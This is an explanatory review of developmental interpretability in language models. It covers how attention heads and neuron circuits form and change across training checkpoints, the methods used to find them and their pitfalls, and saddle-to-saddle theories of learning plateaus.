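# How functional circuits form and are reorganised during neural network training

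## Circuits, subspaces and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights, which training sets from examples. In a trained network, small groups of parts are often responsible for particular abilities, such as closing a quotation or matching a verb to its subject. Researchers call such a group a circuit. Most work on circuits examines the finished network. In a younger field, developmental interpretability, researchers follow circuits through training to learn how they formed and what they replaced. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares the study of finished networks to anatomy and developmental interpretability to embryology.

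### How training changes a network

Training usually starts from random parameters. A loss function turns the network's errors on a set of examples into a single number, which training aims to reduce. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. Gradient descent calculates which way a small change in each parameter would raise the loss, then moves the parameter slightly the other way. Each update, called a step, uses only a small batch of the data, so its direction is a noisy estimate of the one the full dataset would give.

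Many training runs also use weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Write θ for the full list of parameters, L for the loss, η for the step size and λ for the strength of the decay. In its simplest form a step is then

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ) − ηλθ

The middle term follows the data. The last one ignores the data and takes the same small fraction off every weight. If ηλ is 0.0001, a weight that has no effect on the loss falls to about 37% of its size after 10,000 steps. A weight that the loss does depend on shrinks only until the gradient pushes back equally hard. (Large models use optimisers such as Adam and AdamW, which rescale the step separately for each parameter.)

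Grokking is a pattern, best known from small networks trained on arithmetic, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises to new data much later. A network can reach perfect training accuracy (the share of training examples it answers correctly) by memorising, so only test accuracy, measured on examples held back from training, shows whether it has found a rule that applies to new cases. In the usual account, the network first memorises, and a sparser, more general circuit takes over after training accuracy has reached its maximum.

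### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, for each token in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. Each layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

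h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can remove or replace one of them and watch what happens to the output.

The attention term is a sum over several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head computes three short vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier ones, averages the values, weighted by how well each key matches, and writes the result into the stream. The other term comes from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and writes the result back along a fixed direction. Pythia 1B, which researchers in this field often study, has 16 layers with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons in each, for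 a total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

Activations are the numbers that flow through these parts on a given input. They change with the input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

### What counts as a circuit

A circuit is a set of components, here attention heads or neurons, that together carry out one identifiable function. Barez and colleagues define it formally as a part of the network's computational graph, with components as nodes and flows of information as edges. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) also require a circuit to be the smallest such subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. In practice they accept one that recovers at least 80% of the model's performance, so which subgraph counts as smallest depends on the threshold the researcher picks.

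*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clean example. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and found that one of them uses just two neurons and one attention head to close a string with the right kind of quote mark. Both neurons are in the first MLP layer. One activates on an opening quote of either kind, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, the attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type, so the network produces the matching mark. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside a circuit of this sort at its average activation, but performance collapsed when they removed the circuit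 and kept the rest.

Gao and colleagues forced most weights in their models to be exactly zero so that the circuits would be small. Circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss were roughly 16 times larger.

### Subspaces and singular values

Researchers describe a network's activations by direction as well as by neuron, because some of what a network does does not line up with individual neurons. For example, three activations can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space, with one point for each sentence fed to the network. If all the points lie on a flat plane through the origin, two numbers are enough to locate any of them, and the plane is a two-dimensional subspace. If the plane is tilted relative to all three axes, all three activations vary from sentence to sentence, and looking at them one at a time would not reveal the plane.

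Singular values show how many directions a set of points mainly spreads along. The points' positions form the rows of a matrix, and a standard calculation finds the direction of widest spread, then the direction of widest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction has a singular value that measures the spread along it. For specks in a thin sheet of glass, the three values might be 10, 6 and 0.1, and the sharp drop after the second shows that the specks lie close to a plane. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) applied this method to real models by running every attention head on 2,000 artificial sequences and reducing the singular values of its outputs to a single count of the directions in use.

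A weight matrix also has singular values. The input vectors of length one form a sphere, which the matrix turns into a stretched or flattened sphere. The singular values are the half-lengths of the new shape's axes. If a few axes are much longer than the rest, the matrix passes on only a few directions of its input and nearly wipes out the others.

### Four meanings of "low-dimensional"

Papers on training often report that a network's solution is low-dimensional, sparse or compact. Such reports can refer to at least four different things.

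A function may depend on only a few components. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) identified 18 neurons and one attention head that help the fully trained Pythia 1B make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Replacing the activations of these components with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with the activations that occur when the subject has the opposite number moved the preference 83% of the way to the opposite verb. Yao and colleagues do not present these components as the complete mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal, and they chose a few of the candidate neurons by hand.

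A function may also occupy few directions in activation space. In the same circuit, the attention head's output has 256 dimensions, but Yao and colleagues found that a single direction had essentially the head's whole effect. Interventions on the other 255 dimensions barely changed the model's choice of verb. This could not have been predicted from the number of components, because one head is one component whether it uses one direction or all 256. Similarly, the number of directions does not determine the number of coordinates involved, since a single direction in the residual stream can involve all 2,048.

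When the phrase describes a weight matrix, it means that few of the singular values are large. Gao and colleagues imposed a different property, that few of the weights are non-zero. For example, a large identity matrix is mostly zeros but passes on every direction of its input, while a matrix filled with ones has no zeros but passes on only one direction.

Finally, the training path may be low-dimensional. The network's parameters can be treated as one point in a space with an axis for each parameter. Training moves this point, and its path may stay close to a line or a plane even when the space has a billion dimensions. Every weight can still change along such a path, and the final weight matrices may have full rank. The differences between 154 saved checkpoints can span at most 153 directions, however large the network is, so a small number of directions is surprising only when it is small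 compared with 153.

A few inferences between these four senses hold. For example, eight neurons cannot write in more than eight directions, and a weight matrix with two working directions confines its output to a plane. But evidence for one sense is usually not evidence for another. Xu explicitly distinguishes them, describing measurements on activations as half of the account of how circuits emerge and leaving the singular values of the weights to separate work. Much of the disagreement about whether training simplifies a network arises because researchers measured different ones.

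### Public models with saved checkpoints

Studying how a circuit forms requires checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's parameters saved at particular steps of training. Few developers of large models publish them. Most circuit studies rely on *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a collection of models built for this kind of research. The models come in eight sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between small and large models do not come from the data. Checkpoints are closest together at the start of training, when much of the change happens. There is one from before training begins, one at each power of two up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000.

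A circuit found in one training run may not appear in another, because the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, affects which circuit a network ends up with. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in the seed. Two of the runs solved the same task with similar accuracy (99% and 97%), but a single attention head was enough to carry the answer in one, while the other needed five. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the five smallest Pythia sizes with nine new seeds each, changing both the starting parameters and the make-up of the batches. Training went much the same way across seeds, except in two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, where the loss suddenly spiked. That was the largest size they retrained, so findings about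 Pythia 1B, including the agreement circuit above, rest on one run.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes a second family, OLMo, trained on far more text. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the family's first models, released with hundreds of checkpoints, the training data and the code. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) added a mixture-of-experts model, in which many small MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP in each layer. Each layer of OLMoE has 64 experts, and a learned router picks 8 of them for each token.

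| Collection | Parameters | Training tokens | Earliest checkpoints | Later spacing | Details from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | steps 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512 | every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) | Biderman and colleagues |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million, ten runs per size | 300 billion | as Pythia | as Pythia | van der Wal and colleagues |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024 version) | 1 billion | 3 trillion | 2 billion tokens | irregular in published studies | Xu |
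| OLMoE | 6.9 billion, of which 1.3 billion active per token | 5.1 trillion | 20 billion tokens | every 5,000 steps (about 21 billion tokens) | Muennighoff and colleagues, Xu |

The column of earliest checkpoints matters because some circuit components may form before a model's first public checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues found that several kinds of attention head emerge in Pythia after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens. If OLMoE follows a similar timetable, these heads are already in place at its first public checkpoint, so researchers can't use the released files to see them form. Xu makes the same caveat about the OLMo and OLMoE curves, which start at the first published checkpoint rather than at the beginning of the process.

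Newer releases close part of this gap. For *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, Ai2 reran the start of a one-billion-parameter model's training and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps, or about 78 billion tokens. The rerun starts from the same initial parameters as the original run but does not reproduce it exactly, because large-scale training is not fully deterministic. *Olmo 3* (2025) extends public checkpoints to models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses a series of these checkpoints that starts at step 0.

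### Two questions about training

Researchers can use collections like these to study whether structure forms before performance improves. A circuit might assemble, or the activations might settle into a few directions, well before test accuracy rises, at the same time, or only afterwards as a kind of cleanup. Kendiukhov argues that following circuits through training could let developers notice the precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene before it is established. This would work only if those precursors can be detected early enough.

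It is also unclear why training later prunes or reassigns parameters that were already useful. Pruning here means that a parameter stops contributing during ordinary training, not that an engineer deliberately removes it. This sometimes happens because another component has taken over the same function. Weight decay is an obvious candidate, since it shrinks weights that are not needed to keep the loss low. But noise in the gradient steps could produce a similar result, as could drift among the many parameter settings that perform almost equally well, which need not change the network's accuracy.

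## How circuits are identified across checkpoints

Any claim about when a circuit formed, or whether training later pruned it, depends on how researchers found the circuit in each saved copy of the network. Every method has errors of its own, and some of those errors look just like a change in the network. (Whole-network measures such as the local learning coefficient can show that something changed, but they name no components.)

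### Attention-pattern screens

The cheapest method is to measure which positions each attention head attends to. Induction heads are the standard example. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so after "A B … A" it predicts B. To find such heads, a researcher runs a checkpoint on artificial sequences of this form and records how much attention each head, at the second A, gives to the position of B. The result is one score per head, its selectivity:

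selectivity = attention on the target position ÷ average attention on each other position

In a 256-token sequence, a head that puts a sixth of its attention on the target and spreads the rest evenly scores 51. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if it scores at least 50. (The paper gives the denominator as one over the number of other positions. That would cap the score at 255 here, yet one head in Pythia 1B scores nearly 100 million for attending to the previous token, so the real calculation must use measured attention.)

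Xu chose the cut-off of 50 on Pythia 410M and then applied it to other models. In Pythia 1B, three heads reach 50, six reach 30 and eleven reach 10. The full model predicts B correctly on 4.05% of the artificial sequences. Switching off the three heads cuts this to 0.25%, and switching off all eleven cuts it to zero. In OLMo 1B, by contrast, two very selective heads account for almost all of the model's ability to predict B. The number of induction heads found in a model therefore depends partly on the cut-off, more in some models than in others.

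To estimate which selectivity scores arise by chance (the null distribution), Xu recomputed selectivity in Pythia 1B with a random position in place of the true target, 500 times at each of five checkpoints. The 99th percentile of these chance scores stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, which suggests that one threshold can serve for a whole training run. The largest chance score varied much more, from 7 to 767. At three of the five checkpoints it was higher than the score of the best real induction head, so using it as the threshold would have rejected every induction head at those checkpoints. Scoring above the 99th percentile is still weak evidence, because 33 heads do so in the final model and removing a third as many is enough to abolish the behaviour.

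A screen finds only the pattern the researcher thought to look for. One head in OLMoE attends to the earlier copy of the current token, not to the token after it, and its induction score never rises above 1. When Xu zeroed this head's output, accuracy on the induction task still fell by 3.2 percentage points from a baseline of 4.8%, compared with about half a point for random heads in the same layer. A screen can also select a head that contributes little to the task, because a high score does not prove that the rest of the network uses what the head copies.

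### Counting directions

Xu's method for finding circuits has three steps, and the screen is the second. The method first counts the directions that each head's outputs occupy at the position where the network must answer, which requires no guess about the pattern. A head that does the same thing on every input writes along one direction, while a head that retrieves something different each time writes along many.

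There are several ways to turn a list of singular values into a count. Take the values (3, 1, 1, 1):

| Count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential entropy of the normalised values | shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 3.46 |
| Exponential entropy of the normalised squares | shares of 3/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 2.31 |
| Squared sum over sum of squares | 6² ÷ 12 | 3.0 |

The entropy of a set of shares p is H = −Σ p log p, and exp(H) is the number of equal shares that would have the same entropy. Xu calculates exp(H) from the normalised squares of the singular values and calls it the participation ratio, but many researchers use that name for the squared sum over the sum of squares. Some apply this second formula to the squares of the singular values, which gives 1.71 here. All three formulas give 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0). They differ only in between, where squaring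 gives the largest value more weight. Two papers can therefore report quite different dimensions for the same head even when their singular values are identical.

To rank heads over a whole training run, Xu adds up the count over the checkpoints t:

I = Σ max(PR_t − 1, 0) × Δlog(tokens_t)

PR is the exponential entropy of the normalised squares. Subtracting 1 means that a head stuck on a single direction contributes zero. Ranking heads by the difference between their highest and lowest counts would be simpler, but it misranks the first-layer heads in Pythia. Their counts start at about 60, because an untrained head spreads its attention over every position, and end between 2 and 30, a fall that would put them near the top of the list.

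Xu tested the approach on a 51-million-parameter model that learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text. As the model learned, the count for four first-layer heads rose from about 2 to between 22 and 25. Zeroing these heads later cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while zeroing four others in the same layer had no effect. With a different random seed, the count identified four heads in the last two layers, and zeroing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. But zeroing the same four first-layer heads as in the original run cut this model's accuracy to 25%, so the count apparently missed heads that mattered just as much.

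The count I does worse in larger models. In Pythia 410M, only three of the eleven heads that pass the induction screen are among the 30 with the highest values of I. Removing the six heads with the highest values lowered accuracy from 3.7% to 2.1%, whereas removing the eleven that passed the screen lowered it to zero. Xu therefore treats the count as a general sign of specialised work, uses the screen to find the heads for a given task, and relies on ablation, the third step, for any causal claim.

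### Attribution scores

Neurons can't be screened by attention pattern as heads can, and there are far more of them. Yao and colleagues report that one causal test takes one or two seconds. At that rate, testing each of Pythia 1B's 131,000 neurons at one position in the sentence would take 1.5 to 3 days per checkpoint. Attribution methods estimate every neuron's effect at once, and the one Yao and colleagues used took 40 seconds.

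The researcher supplies a set of prompts and a number m that measures the behaviour, such as the difference in log probability between the right and wrong verb. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the slope of m with respect to every activation a. Multiplying the slope by a proposed change in the activation predicts the effect on m:

score = (a_other − a) × ∂m/∂a

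If a neuron's activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on another, and the slope is 0.1, the predicted effect of replacing the first value with the second is −0.2. The result is a list of components, or of the connections between them, ranked by predicted effect.

The prediction assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole change, but in a neural network it often changes. For example, when an attention head already gives 99% of its attention to one token, its slope is close to zero, even if a different prompt would send its attention elsewhere. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two activations, and EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) uses them to score connections. Relevance patching instead computes the slope in a simplified copy of the network, with every nonlinear step frozen at its value on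 the current prompt. Attention weights stay fixed, and each neuron's activation function becomes a constant multiplier. Yao and colleagues used a version that needs only the original prompt and multiplies each activation by its slope.

They also tested how far the ranking depends on such choices. All 18 neurons in their final agreement circuit ranked in the top 35 under both relevance patching and integrated gradients. When they changed whether the slope could pass through later MLPs, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. This instability further down the list could matter at early checkpoints, where the computation is spread over hundreds of neurons and a poor ranking would make a circuit look larger than it is. Their main comparison still held under both versions, with the 16 highest-ranked neurons supplying about a tenth of the available gain in necessity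 at step 2,000 and about half at the end.

Attribution can also fail when researchers use it to assemble a whole circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that one form of EAP-IG has the best average result on a benchmark of circuit-finding methods. But on the paper's own copying task, the EAP-IG circuits kept only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, while circuits of equal size found by ACDC kept 79–99%. ACDC is an algorithm that goes through the connections one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. EAP-IG ranks each connection separately, so the best-scoring ones may not join up into a path from input to output.

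### Ablation and patching

A high score only predicts that a component contributes to the behaviour, so researchers test it by intervening on the network. In ablation, they replace the component's output with zero or its average. In patching, they replace it with the component's output on a different input. They choose the set of components, the pairs of prompts and the replacement value, then measure what share of the behaviour is lost or transferred.

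Yao and colleagues measure verb agreement by the gap G, the average of log[p(correct verb) / p(wrong verb)]. A gap of 3.48, Pythia 1B's average at the end of training, means that on a typical prompt the correct verb is about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. They define necessity as

necessity = (G_original − G_ablated) / G_original

Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduces the gap to 0.76, so necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. The correct verb is still about twice as probable as the wrong one, so a circuit can be 78% necessary even if the model gets most sentences right without it.

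For sufficiency, the other prompt in each pair has a subject of the opposite number ("The key" in place of "The keys"). Running the model on that prompt while scoring the same two verbs gives a gap of −3.48. This is the largest shift that one would expect from patching:

sufficiency = (G_original − G_patched) / (G_original − G_swapped)

Patching the circuit's activations from the swapped prompt into the original run moves the gap to −2.29. Sufficiency is therefore (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%. (In small networks trained on arithmetic, restricted and excluded loss are a similar pair of measures.)

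Both ratios are unreliable until a model has learned the task. If the gap is only 0.05 and an ablation happens to change it by 0.1, necessity is 200%. Yao and colleagues therefore leave their earliest checkpoints out of the comparison of heads, so the method provides little information about the period when a circuit first forms.

The terms also vary in meaning between papers. Bayat Makou and colleagues define sufficiency as the accuracy that remains when only the circuit's connections carry the correct signal and everything else carries a corrupted one. Yao and colleagues instead change the circuit and leave the rest of the model alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues measure necessity as the accuracy left after they corrupt the circuit, so a low figure means that the circuit is necessary. A score of 83% therefore means different things in the two papers.

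The size of a circuit depends on the threshold here too. Yao and colleagues add neurons in ranked order until necessity and sufficiency both reach 50%. They test only neuron counts that are powers of two and interpolate between them, so a count such as 42 neurons is an estimate. In Pythia 1B the count falls between step 50,000 and the end of training, but with a threshold of 70% it rises. They think it rises because the final circuit relies more on neurons at the position of the verb, which they don't include in this count.

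Any large ablation does some damage, so as a control, Xu removes the same number of random heads from the same layers. But a single random draw can be very misleading. In one test on Pythia 1B, removing a random set of heads raised induction accuracy from 4.05% to 36%, and Xu could not find out why. Eight further draws averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%.

Backup components can make an important component look useless. In Xu's code-word model, zeroing the four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, or 37 in total. Zeroing them together lowered it by 69, so when one head was zeroed, the others partly made up for it. Sometimes this compensation begins only after the intervention. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which other heads contributed more once researchers had ablated the main ones. A head whose individual effect shrinks across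 checkpoints may therefore still be contributing, because a backup may have formed. Ablating heads in groups helps to distinguish this from a head that has stopped contributing, but only if the group includes the backup.

### Learned subspaces

Ablation and patching usually treat a whole head or neuron as the unit, although a function may use only one direction of a head's output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for that direction. It needs pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, a place in the network to intervene, and a number of dimensions fixed in advance. With one dimension, it learns a unit vector u and changes only the part of the activation h that lies along it:

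h_new = h_original + u (u · (h_other − h_original))

Training adjusts u until this change makes the model answer as if it had received the other prompt. The model's parameters stay fixed. Researchers can then measure the resulting direction's necessity and sufficiency as they would for any component.

Yao and colleagues trained DAS on 400 sentence pairs to find the single direction in the agreement circuit's attention head. Its necessity and sufficiency were both about 71%, slightly higher than the whole head's. DAS searches every possible direction for one that changes the answer, so it could find one that the model does not normally use. If that had happened here, patching the head's other 255 dimensions should have changed the verb, but when Yao and colleagues tried this, it hardly did.

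DAS finds only the distinction that its training pairs contain, and the result applies to one place in one checkpoint. Yao and colleagues found that the number direction changed from layer to layer as MLPs wrote more information into the residual stream. Likewise, a direction learned on the final model may have no effect 100,000 steps earlier, either because the information is missing or because it lies along another direction. Researchers can learn a new direction at each checkpoint, but they then need a way to match directions across checkpoints.

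### Crosscoders

Crosscoders deal with the matching problem by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once. They build on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature ideally stands for something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Two autoencoders trained on two checkpoints produce two unrelated dictionaries. A crosscoder reads the activations x_c from every checkpoint c on the same text and computes one shared list of feature strengths f, from which it reconstructs each checkpoint's activations separately:

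f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

E_c and D_c are matrices learned for each checkpoint, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on active features. The penalty keeps most entries of f at zero.

In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut applied this to pretraining. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B (a multilingual model), using two or three checkpoints at a time and 400 million tokens. To find out when a feature matters, they estimated its effect on subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint and divided the absolute value by the total across checkpoints, which gives the feature's relative indirect effect. For example, a Pythia 1B feature that detects the word "woman" has relative indirect effects of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at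 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it mattered much less at the middle checkpoint than at the other two.

An older measure compares the lengths of a feature's columns in the matrices D_c, regardless of the task. Bayazit and colleagues checked this measure and the relative indirect effect against direct ablation of the ten most important features for each kind of sentence. For one kind, in a comparison of Pythia at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the rank correlation with the ablation results was 0.93 for the relative indirect effect and 0.32 for the older measure. The relative indirect effect's advantage was usually smaller than this, and in a few of the OLMo comparisons the older measure did slightly better.

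Pythia 1B's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The important early features detected particular words or word endings, such as "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, the model had features for whole classes of words, such as plural nouns for people, and by 286 billion it had features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. The features behind agreement therefore kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. OLMo 1B's features changed similarly over 3 trillion tokens. In BLOOM, features shared between languages replaced features specific to one language, mainly among languages written in the Latin script.

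This account warrants caution. Bayazit and colleagues named the features by reading the texts that activated them most, which requires judgement, and they estimated the effects with integrated gradients. Each crosscoder covers one layer, so a feature that seems to vanish may have moved to another layer. The crosscoder also fits some checkpoints better than others. In the three-way comparison on Pythia, replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The crosscoder therefore captures the final checkpoint least well, and that is where the most abstract features appear. A crosscoder also does not show which heads and neurons produce a feature, so it cannot replace the search for circuits.

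### A separate search at every checkpoint

The easiest way to study how a circuit formed is to find it in the final model and then plot the same components at earlier checkpoints. This plot nearly always shows steady growth because it includes only components that survived. The two most selective induction heads at OLMoE's first public checkpoint score 165 and 156 there, but 3 and 1 by the end of training. A study that started from the final circuit would miss both heads and their decline. Xu found them by screening every head at every checkpoint.

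The same bias affects claims about how early a circuit is in place. Two-thirds of the final induction heads in Xu's three models already pass the screen within the first 0.3–2% of training, but this figure does not show which other heads were performing induction at that point.

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a circuit's formation can be dated, even when the search is repeated at each checkpoint. In Pythia 1B, the selectivity of the strongest induction head rises from 4 at 1.1 billion tokens to 172 at 6.3 billion. Xu sampled no checkpoints in between, although public ones exist at about 2 and 4 billion. Wide spacing can also make a gradual change look sudden. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token jumps from 7% to 70% between neighbouring points on Xu's graph, but those points are 147 billion tokens apart.

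Numerical precision can also cause problems, particularly at the start of training. To save memory, researchers often run models with 16-bit numbers, in which the smallest positive value is about 0.00000006. In Pythia 1B's early checkpoints, some attention values used in the denominator of the selectivity score fall below this and round to zero, which leaves the score undefined. Xu had to use 32-bit numbers for these checkpoints.

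### Different circuits, one mechanism

Searching each checkpoint separately avoids the bias towards survivors, but two searches may return different circuits even when the network computes the same thing in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and has to predict D. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, which produced 75 circuits.

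In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band shared more connections than circuits from different bands, which suggested that the circuits were specialised. But the difference was tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches. In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%.

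Bayat Makou and colleagues next tested whether the differences affected what the circuits do. They took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit, added them to the connections shared by all the circuits, and measured accuracy on every band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The researchers conclude that the algorithm samples from a large set of interchangeable circuits. When several routes carry the same signal, the algorithm can delete any one of them without much effect, and which one it keeps depends on small chance differences in the data.

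A null result like this might only mean that the tests were too weak. As a check, the same procedure was applied to small transformers trained on a task with two rules that used different groups of components. In six such models, it detected both the structural and the functional difference. It could still miss very small effects, and it does not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

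The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide its flaws. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, because almost any circuit seems to work with so many extra connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs rather than the stage of training, but the same reasoning applies to checkpoints. If the circuits found by two searches of a single checkpoint share 40% of their connections, then a 40% overlap between an early and a late checkpoint is no evidence that training changed anything. To show turnover, a change in which components carry out a function, a researcher needs to repeat the search at each checkpoint and measure how much the results vary. Causal tests can then settle whether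 the change is real. If ablating the early components as a group destroys the behaviour at the early checkpoint, but does no more harm at the late one than ablating randomly chosen components, then the function no longer depends on them.

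## How a circuit assembles during training

A loss curve often stays almost flat for a long time and then falls steeply. The curve alone doesn't show whether the circuit responsible grew steadily before the fall or formed by chance at that moment. The two explanations involve different mathematics and imply different limits on how much warning a researcher could get.

### Growth in a two-layer linear network

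Steady growth can look abrupt even in a network with two layers and no nonlinear functions. Suppose that an input x should produce the output sx. The first layer multiplies x by a weight a and the second multiplies the result by b, so the network's output is abx. Write u = ab for the strength of the pattern learned so far. If the error is ½(s − ab)², gradient descent in very small steps gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)

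db/dt = a(s − ab)

The speed of each weight is proportional to the other weight. When both are close to zero, both barely move, however large the error is. If they start equal they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

To solve this, divide both sides by u(s − u), which splits into two simple fractions, and integrate from the starting strength u₀:

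ln[u / (s − u)] = ln[u₀ / (s − u₀)] + 2st

At half strength u equals s − u and the left side is zero, which leaves

t_half = ln[(s − u₀) / u₀] / 2s

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Starting from u₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength s = 2 reaches half its final value at time ln(1999)/4 = 1.90, and a pattern of strength s = 1 does so at ln(999)/2 = 3.45.

Most of the growth happens while the loss hardly changes. By time 0.9, the stronger pattern has grown to 36 times its starting strength, but its error has fallen by less than 4%. The pattern's strength then climbs from 10% to 90% of its final value between times 1.35 and 2.45. If both patterns start at a millionth instead of a thousandth, the half-times become 3.63 and 6.91, but each climb takes as long as before. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateau without slowing the rise, which makes the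 rise look more sudden.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for networks with many inputs and outputs. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into patterns, each with a singular value that is its strength s. The network learns stronger patterns first. In the example above, the weaker pattern is at only 4% of its final strength when the stronger one is half learned. The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering, but simulations from small random weights still followed it closely. A nonlinear network also did so on one task, though Saxe and colleagues expected that agreement to depend on the problem.

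The plateaus occur near saddle points. At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero, but the point is a saddle because the error falls if the weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. After learning the stronger pattern, the network passes close to a second saddle, where that pattern is complete and the other is still near zero. In these linear networks every stationary point except the best solutions is a saddle, so no plateau is permanent.

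### Saddle-to-saddle learning in other networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended this explanation to networks built from neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across an image) or attention heads, all of which they call units. They proved that a stationary point of a small network remains one when the network is embedded in a larger one, for example by adding units with zero weights. They also proved that training preserves some arrangements of weights. Two identical units receive identical gradients and stay identical, and in many architectures a unit with zero weights stays at zero. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time. Small random weights only approximate these arrangements, so the network eventually drifts away from them, often with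 one more unit active, and approaches the next saddle.

Two different processes can produce these stages. In linear networks, the strongest remaining pattern in the data outgrows the others in every neuron at once, so the weight matrices have low rank but no neuron is idle. In simplified attention without the softmax, the head with the largest starting weights outgrows the other heads. For example, if weights grow according to dv/dt = v², one that starts at 0.002 reaches 1 at time 499, when one that started at 0.001 has only reached 0.002. This leaves a few large heads and many tiny ones. The loss curves can therefore look similar whether a network has low-rank weight matrices or only a few large components.

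Zhang and colleagues confirmed predictions of the theory in simulations. Adding heads to the simplified attention model shortened its plateaus, because the largest random starting weights are closer together when there are more heads. Adding neurons to a linear network made little difference. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau but the first from the linear network, but not from the attention model. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus in both. Networks that use tanh, a common S-shaped nonlinear function, need not pass from saddle to saddle, and the theory's analysis of how weights grow applies only to two-layer networks.

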